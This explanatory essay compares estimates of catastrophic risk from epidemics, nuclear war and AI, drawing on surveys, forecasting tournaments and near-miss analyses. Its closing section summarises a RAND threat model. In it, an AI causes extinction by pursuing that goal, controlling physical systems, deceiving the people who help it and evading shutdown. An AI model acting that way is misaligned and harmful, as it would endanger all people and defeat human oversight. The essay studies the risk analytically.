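Nature can kill millions of people without coming close to causing human extinction. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often severe epidemics occur from a record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. The record stops at 1945 because vaccines and effective drugs ended many later epidemics. The researchers had death tolls for 182 of the epidemics and measured the intensity of each as the share of humanity it killed per year.

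The intensities follow a curve with a heavy tail, so extreme epidemics are only a little rarer than mild ones. Near the top of the range, an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely. Marani and colleagues combined this curve with the number of epidemics each year, which varied ninefold over the centuries. If a year has n epidemics, and each has a chance P of staying below some intensity, the chance that all of them do is P^n. Using the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, they estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once in 400 years, compared with once in 91 years around 1918.

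The best-known result from Marani and colleagues is a 38% lifetime chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. That estimate assumes a 100-year life and a pandemic with eight times the recorded COVID-19 deaths, which were running at about 2.5 million a year. The multiplier comes from modelling of what might have happened in some countries without lockdowns and other restrictions. A pandemic that severe should recur every 209 years, and one that kills at the recorded rate every 59 years. Over 80 years, the chance is about 32% for the worse pandemic and 75% for one at the recorded rate.

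Many more people live through a pandemic than die in one. The worse event would kill about 0.26% of humanity a year. If it lasted two years, a person with a 32% chance of experiencing it would have roughly a 1 in 600 risk of dying from it. Even larger pandemics would add to that risk. Modern medicine should reduce the toll, since the curve describes epidemics that nobody could stop with a vaccine.

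Epidemics may become more frequent, however. New diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, and researchers have linked this to environmental changes that bring people into contact with animal diseases. If the current rate of emergence tripled, which Marani and colleagues consider consistent with recent trends, the 38% would become 76%. *Global, regional, and national impact of epidemic disasters on health workforce equality* counts 1,185 epidemic events from 1990 to 2019 and finds them becoming more frequent in many poorer countries, though better reporting could explain part of that increase.

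### Five centuries of catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters for events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. He found 17, of which eight were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

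Among these events, frequency falls roughly in proportion to the death toll, so a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity should be a tenth as common as one that kills 1%. That is 0.2% a year, or a 15% chance over 80 years. The pattern presumably breaks down before extinction. If it didn't, the chance of extinction would be 1 in 5,000 a year, and humanity could hardly have survived for 200,000 years.

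Even the smaller catastrophes matter for one person's risk of death. A 2% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1% of people means an individual risk of at least 0.02% a year, or 1.6% over 80 years, which is higher than an American's current risk from cars. But this estimate may be too high for the present, because catastrophes have become rarer since about 1950. Steinhardt's broader list, which includes events that killed as little as 0.1% of humanity, has nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second. He expects the improvement in food supply to last but is less sure about the peace. Older records are also patchy, so any long-run trend is hard to judge.

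Steinhardt attributes most of the damage to large natural events such as droughts, to self-replicating organisms that their victims had not adapted to resist, and to organised groups seeking land, resources or power. These causes often combined. In the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate drove infected rodents towards towns, and famine had already weakened the people they reached.

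Technology hardly appears as a direct cause, and industrial accidents were far too small to make the list. Steinhardt finds this somewhat reassuring about new technologies in general. The categories may understate technology's role, though, since a death from a machine gun counts as a death from war. Steinhardt is more worried about AI because it can copy itself, adapt quickly and perhaps coordinate better than people do. He estimates from the historical rate that there is a 5% chance a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he guesses that AI adds another 10 percentage points.

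## How large was the nuclear risk of the Cold War, and how large is it now?

Nuclear war is the closest precedent for a human-made danger to everyone at once. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, so the risk can't be estimated from yearly deaths, as it can for cars. Researchers have instead studied near misses, asked experts, and reasoned from the decades without a nuclear war. Scouras compares several such methods in *Reflections* and concludes that none is enough by itself. Central estimates from these methods mostly lie between 0.05% and 2% a year. Over 80 years, those rates give a chance of nuclear war between 4% and 80%.

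### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American leaders learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The two sides probably came closer to nuclear war in the 13 days before they reached an agreement than at any other time. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said 1 in 100, and Douglas Dillon, who sat on the committee that advised Kennedy, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. These estimates may differ partly because Kennedy was talking about war and Dillon about a nuclear exchange.

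The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman (2022) points out in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the Americans did not know Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, which many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured. They also did not know that the Soviet submarines their destroyers were attacking carried nuclear torpedoes. According to an account that emerged only in 2002, one captain ordered his crew to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of using it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman suggests that the chance of the submarine using it was around 25%, because one of the two officers wanted to. This figure is closer to a guess than a measurement, as are many of the probabilities in near-miss analysis.

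Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the nuclear risk between 1955 and 2021. A month is only 0.13% of that period, so on his estimate the danger that month was nearly 80 times the average. If Kennedy's odds were right, and war would have meant nuclear war, the crisis carried as much risk as 40 to 69 years at a steady 1% a year. An average rate can still give the right lifetime total, but most years are safer than the average and a few are far more dangerous.

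### Counting near misses

Hellman argues that analysts can study nuclear deterrence by working out how often events that could have led to war have occurred, and how likely those events were to do so. He compares this to studying the warning signs before the Concorde crash of July 2000. No Concorde had crashed before then, but its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a burst tyre led to a fuel leak and then a fire.

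In 2008 Hellman tried this for a single path, a new crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, sets out the steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. He counted about three possible starting events in 50 years, or 6% a year, and gave each a one-third chance of becoming a major crisis. With a chance of 10% to 50% for each of the last two steps, the yearly risk is:

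6% × 1/3 × (10% to 50%) × (10% to 50%) = 0.02% to 0.5%

He called this a lower bound because it leaves out every other path. But that holds only if the chances for this path are right, and the last two steps have never happened.

Hellman's later estimate of the risk from all paths to nuclear war is about 1% a year. He rules out 10% because the chance of getting through 60 years without a war would be only 1 in 400. He rules out 0.1% because the world could then expect to last 1,000 years, and he doubts it would survive the ten to twenty Cuban-scale crises that would occur in that time. His argument against 0.1% is weaker. One such crisis every 60 years, with a 10% chance of war each time, gives a risk of 0.17% a year, which is much closer to 0.1% than to 1%. Hellman says the chance of war in 1962 was greater than 10%, but it would have to be 60% for these crises alone to produce a risk of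 1% a year. Otherwise most of the risk must come from smaller crises and accidents.

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) puts the chance of nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War at 44%, or 1.3% a year. In this estimate, most of the risk came from accidents. To estimate the risk from crises, Lundgren started roughly halfway between Kennedy's odds and Bundy's, then lowered the result because no war had happened, which gave 14% for the whole Cold War. To estimate the risk from accidents, he weighted each known mishap by how easily leaders could have mistaken it for an attack, which gave 35%. A missile warning that left leaders fifteen minutes or less to decide counted five times as much as an ordinary mishap during a crisis.

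Most of Lundgren's 35% figure for accidents comes from one incident. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and procedure required him to treat it as real. He was right, as the satellites had picked up sunlight. Lundgren counts this as the only case in which the system mistook a mishap for an attack. Without it, his figure for accidents would fall to 15%, and his total for the Cold War to about 27%. Someone who thinks Petrov was simply doing his job well could accept most of Lundgren's method and arrive at little more than half the total risk.

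*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch nuclear weapons. From 1977 to 1983, American warning systems produced between 43 and 255 low-level alerts a year, and either zero or two a year that were serious enough for a threat conference. No American false alarm is known to have reached the next stage, where the president must decide whether to launch. A Russian false alarm did in 1995, when radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile.

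After running the model 10,000 times with different inputs, Barrett and colleagues got an average risk of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. The least certain input is the chance that a leader who receives a convincing false alarm will launch. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which nobody launched. With only one such case, this method still gives an average chance of 1 in 3. They acknowledge that the method is better at producing a range than a best estimate. The model also leaves out many ways the system could fail, which could make its estimates too low.

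A longer list of incidents would not settle how large the risk was, because researchers disagree about what a caught error means. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) collects 60 incidents as a first step towards an estimate. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concludes that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and war was not close. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014) finds a good deal of luck in the same history. A false alarm is reassuring if three separate checks would have stopped it, but not if only one man's hunch did, and outsiders often can't tell which was the case.

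### Asking experts

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions) about the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. The survey defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The last column below extends each median to 80 years at the same yearly rate.

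| Group | Median risk by 2045 | Middle half of answers | Median over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 18% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 4% |
| US public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 33% |

The experts' median is about 0.24% a year, a quarter of Hellman's estimate. The real gap is wider, because the experts' figure includes wars that could kill 10 million people without being the full-scale war he has in mind. Even at the experts' rate, the lifetime risk is 18%, slightly worse than one round of Russian roulette. Hellman's *Rethinking National Security* makes the same comparison for a risk of 1 in 500 a year.

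The experts' answers varied widely around the median. Over 80 years, the middle half would run from 4% to 54%. The superforecasters agreed more closely, but they earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or so, and it is unclear how well their skill carries over to a rare event two decades away. A third of the participants gave at least one set of answers that contradicted itself or their written reasoning, although such answers made up fewer than 5% of all the forecasts. Very few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the wars they were asked about would begin.

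Forecasting nuclear risk over shorter periods is no easier. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London in the following month (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their estimates ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000.

Past surveys offer little help in deciding whom to trust. In 2005, the median answer among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but there was an 80% chance of that even if the estimate was right. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that expert judgement is often the only information available on parts of the problem. It suggests that comparing the risk under different policies may be more useful than estimating its absolute level.

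### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The remaining method needs no judgements about Petrov or Kennedy. If the hazard had been constant since 1945, the chance of getting through 80 years without a nuclear war would be:

| Yearly hazard | Chance of 80 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against an annual risk of 5% but almost no evidence against 1%. Someone who initially thought 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now favour 0.1% by only about two to one. A shorter record rules out even less. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the warning systems in their model had worked in much the same way since 1975, so they used the 37 years to 2012 and could reject only rates above 8% a year.

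Estimating the yearly risk of nuclear war from the historical record requires an assumption about which levels of risk were plausible before 1945. If every yearly risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely, the estimate after 80 years without nuclear war is about 1.2%. The assumption Lundgren uses when nothing is known gives more weight to risks near 0% and 100%, and leads to an estimate of about 0.6%. The choice between these assumptions, on which few people have strong views, therefore changes the estimate by a factor of two. Both figures average the risk across 1962 and much calmer years, so neither is a good guide to the danger in any particular year.

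### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that even this weak evidence could mislead, because of the survivorship bias that also complicates the 200,000-year record of human survival. Suppose that a disaster strikes half of all worlds and kills everyone in nine-tenths of those it strikes. Among the worlds where people survive, only 1 in 11 will have the disaster in its past, although the true chance was 1 in 2. The paper is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* applies the argument to nuclear war. On this view, people alive today would look back on a Cold War without a nuclear war however dangerous it had been.

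Several writers reject this conclusion. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover a catastrophe that had wiped out life, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. To see why, suppose someone has a revolver that is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet in its six chambers, and they pull the trigger ten times, spinning the cylinder before each pull. Although they could never observe their own death, if they survive they should be about 86% confident that the gun is empty, because a loaded gun would have had about an 84% chance of killing them.

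The same reasoning applies to whole worlds. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* considers a universe with 100 worlds at low nuclear risk and 100 at high risk. If the risks are 0.1% and 1% a year, and any nuclear war kills everyone, about 92 of the safer worlds and 45 of the riskier ones survive for 80 years. Roughly two-thirds of the surviving worlds are the safer kind, which gives the same two-to-one odds in favor of low risk as ordinary statistics with no correction for anthropic shadow.

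A comment on *Anthropically Blind*, another reply to the argument, points out that people born after the Cold War never lived through the gamble, and that many of them would never have existed if it had gone badly. Philosophers still dispute whether such people should treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted, and the answer determines whether they can reason like the person with the revolver.

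Even if the anthropic shadow argument were right, the effect would be small for nuclear war, because most wars would leave many survivors to look back on them. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, 55% of hypothetical worlds would have had one after 80 years. If each war halved the number of people who could later look back on it, 38% of all those looking back would still have a war in their past. The absence of nuclear war so far would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence of safety, but still evidence.

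### From war to death and extinction

The chance of a nuclear war is higher, often many times higher, than one person's chance of dying in it. Ten million deaths, the threshold for a catastrophe in the survey by Williams and colleagues, is only about 0.12% of humanity. If every catastrophe the experts expected killed only that many people, a 5% chance of one by 2045 would give an average person a 1 in 16,000 chance of dying in it.

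Famine could make the toll much larger. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and ruin harvests. People could starve in countries that no missile had hit. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan, which together have about 300 nuclear weapons, causes a famine that kills up to a billion people. Barrett and colleagues warn that a war between the United States and Russia could severely reduce food production for years. These projections depend on how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how well countries would share the remaining food. The National Academies list fires and nuclear winter among the effects that researchers still need to understand better.

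The table below shows an average person's chance of dying in a nuclear war over 80 years. It assumes at most one war and ignores other causes of death. Counting those other causes would lower every figure.

| Source of the yearly rate | Chance of war in 80 years | Chance of dying if it kills one person in eight | Chance of dying if it kills half of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in Williams and colleagues | 4% | 0.5% | 2% |
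| Experts in Williams and colleagues | 18% | 2% | 9% |
| Hellman | 55% | 7% | 28% |

An American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1%. Nuclear war is a larger risk in every case here except the one that combines the superforecasters' rate with the smaller death toll. The comparison is least certain for the first two rows, because many of the wars the forecasters had in mind might kill far fewer than a billion people.

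Barrett and colleagues mention human extinction as a possible result of a large nuclear war, but Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how one could permanently end civilisation. Someone can therefore think nuclear war is quite likely and still rank it low as an existential risk. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters separate questions about nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction. The median expert gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%.

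### The risk today

Ord said in early 2024 that "nuclear risk is up". Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war than he had expected when he wrote his book, although tension had fallen from its peak. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. Ord thought that arsenals, which had shrunk since 1986, would probably start to grow. Larger arsenals would also weaken his reason for doubting that nuclear war could cause extinction, since that reason applies to the arsenals of the time. The National Academies found it unclear in 2023 whether the overall risk was rising or falling.

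Hellman's estimate was much higher. In October 2022 he compared each year of the war in Ukraine to one round of Russian roulette, a risk of about 17%. The next three years passed without a nuclear war, but the chance of that was 58% even at his rate, so the outcome is only weak evidence against his estimate. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed in the war's third year gave a far lower median estimate of 5% over about two decades. A later version of that study, presented at the Harvard Kennedy School, reports the same median. In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that it knew of no systematic test of whether disagreement as wide as that over London is normal in nuclear forecasting.

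Survey participants also said how particular events would change their estimates. The median expert would triple the estimate if fighting between Russia and the United States killed 500 people by 2030, which they gave a 5% chance, and roughly double it if China invaded Taiwan, which they gave a 25% chance. Many other events made no difference to the median forecast, including missile submarines becoming easier to detect, even though this could weaken deterrence.

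Governments can also lower the risk. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the median risk of an accidental war falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if the United States and Russia both keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders would have longer to recognise a false alarm. The median expert in the 2024 survey thought six policies together would halve the risk of catastrophe by 2045. One of the two most popular was a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis, and the experts gave it a 15% chance of being built.

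## How large is the risk from AI, and what do the estimates rest on?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe run from about 0.1% to 99.99%, and all of them are personal judgements. The estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions, but they still differ widely when the question is the same.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which produced the 8% and 4% forecasts of nuclear catastrophe, also estimated the risk from AI. About half were superforecasters and half were experts. *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) explains that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance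 of causing extinction. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction at 3%, about eight times as high.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

Most of the forecasters will be dead before anyone can check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting one another's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the participants who best predicted the others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. This is only mild evidence for the lower figures, because predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do.

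### Why four months of debate changed so few minds

The organisers also offered money for changing people's minds, but neither side persuaded the other much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants were mostly looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where the result couldn't embarrass them for decades. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But someone who sincerely believes that present systems are fairly safe and that later ones won't be would make the same forecasts.

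Perhaps people didn't engage. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants complained that others had barely joined in. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

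The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to notice AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. The estimates are for extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100, and exclude a future in which AI permanently rules over a comfortable human population.

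Both the worried group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that the next thousand years would bring at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

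The sceptics' 30% and the other group's 40% differ little as estimates of the risk to humanity. The two groups disagree much more about the risk within the lifetimes of people now alive, because the sceptics place most of their 30% after those people have died.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. A single test result is unlikely to overturn the beliefs each side started from. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has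 often driven others extinct, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

Some of the 2022 tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and they show that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

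This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' extinction figure somewhat. When the organisers asked them to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median rose more than fourfold, to about 1%. But the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Accuracy on these questions also didn't correlate with views about long-term risk.

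### How the sample and the wording change the answer

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They worded the question about risk in several ways, and 1,321 people answered a version asking for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

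That question has no deadline, so readers cannot convert the 5% into a yearly risk. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who thought extinction nearly impossible and disempowerment quite likely would have to give a single number for both.

The results of surveys like this depend on who replies, and an earlier one in the series, from 2022, had a response rate of 17%. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias towards researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. It is hard to say how these two biases affect the estimate of risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or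 because people who already worry are more likely to study them.

People at more selective gatherings give much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question before a discussion of the subject, and the mean answer was 50.5%. At a February 2026 summit for leaders in the field of existential risk, the median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Even in the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

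Wording can matter even more than the sample. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages, but 1 in 15 million when it used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this. That is plausible, but the effect would still be large even if they were a thousand times less susceptible.

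In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reports asking 241 AI language models, on 6 November 2026, the exact question that Grace and colleagues had used. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This closer agreement is not a reason for more confidence in the figure, because the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included the published surveys. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Developers also shape how models answer such questions. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and Kauk treats price as a rough guide to ability. But no one knows whether the higher figures reflect better reasoning about AI or better recall of what people have written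 about it. The survey shows how models answer questions about the risk, but provides almost no evidence about the risk itself.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most of these human estimates predate current AI systems, and the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The best recent replacement comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same pool of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

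The experts made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI is still a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's figures were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

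Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, the medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that for the rest of the century.

The experts also estimated the risk of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of their total to AI. With slow progress, the share was roughly 30%. Some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Experts who reason this way could be counting catastrophes that would have happened anyway, so the two-thirds share does not measure how much risk AI adds.

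*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher estimates. They come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, experts with relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

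That is more than twenty times what the other panel forecast for 2030 even assuming rapid progress, but the two panels were forecasting very different events. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. A million people is about one in 8,200 people alive. If every catastrophe covered by the 21.5% killed exactly a million people, an average person's chance of dying in one would be about 1 in 38,000.

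Many of the catastrophes might kill nobody. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion without a single disaster. The estimates for the 24 risks can't be added together, because the risks overlap and one event could belong to several of them. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. With practical, affordable safeguards, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

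### The estimates on one scale

Individuals' estimates get the most publicity and are usually the vaguest. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a more precise one in September 2026, specifying both an outcome and a period. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that events go "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, but that phrase could cover anything from a terrible war to extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's estimate and a 2023 estimate by Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20%.

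Scribner collected several more estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes some unspecified kind of disaster. Elon Musk's was around 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's was 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% in August 2026 but said that anyone offering such numbers was "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun agreed that such numbers were guesses. He called doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust but gave no number.

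The table puts the estimates in rough order of date. The last column gives the constant yearly risk that would produce the stated total.

| Who | Date | Endpoint | Period | Estimate | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Oct 2022 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Oct 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.005% |
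| Tournament AI experts | Oct 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Sceptics in the follow-up | May 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | To 2100 | 0.12% | 0.0015% |
| Worried experts in the follow-up | May 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | To 2100 | 20% | 0.29% |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% | – |
| Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 20% | – |
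| Amodei | 2023 | Civilisation-scale catastrophe | None | 10–25% | – |
| Experts in Saeri and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar harm | 5 years | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| Summit attendees | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | 0.39% |
| Panel experts, slow AI progress | June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 2% | 0.03% |
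| Panel experts, rapid AI progress | June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 10% | 0.14% |
| Hinton | Aug 2026 | "Doom" | None | 10–20% | – |
| Hubinger | Sept 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Above 10% | Above 1.05% |
| Musk | Reported 2026 | "Doom" | None | About 20% | – |
| Yampolskiy | Reported 2026 | "Doom" | None | 99.99% | – |
| LeCun | Reported 2026 | "Doom" | None | Well below nuclear holocaust | – |
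| Language models (Kauk) | Nov 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% | – |

The yearly risk an estimate implies depends heavily on its deadline. Amodei's 25% would imply a yearly risk of 2.8% if he meant within ten years, but 0.38% if he meant within 75 years. Among the estimates that are specific enough to compare, Hubinger's estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is more than 200 times that of the 2022 superforecasters. Four years of AI progress separate the two, and Hubinger's figure covers only the next ten years, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

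### What it would take to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked whether AI could cause human extinction if it set out to, leaving aside how likely it was to try. Their 2025 study began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), lead author Vermeer explains how the team tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

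Nuclear weapons looked insufficient to cause human extinction. Even if AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, they would not irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. To cause extinction, AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves when the outbreak began.

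Ordinary global warming would also leave some habitable places, even if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the planet uninhabitable, if AI could arrange their production without anyone stopping it.

The hypothesis therefore did not quite hold. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it would not happen by accident. An AI system would need to have extinction as its goal, control key physical systems, get people to help it while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died.

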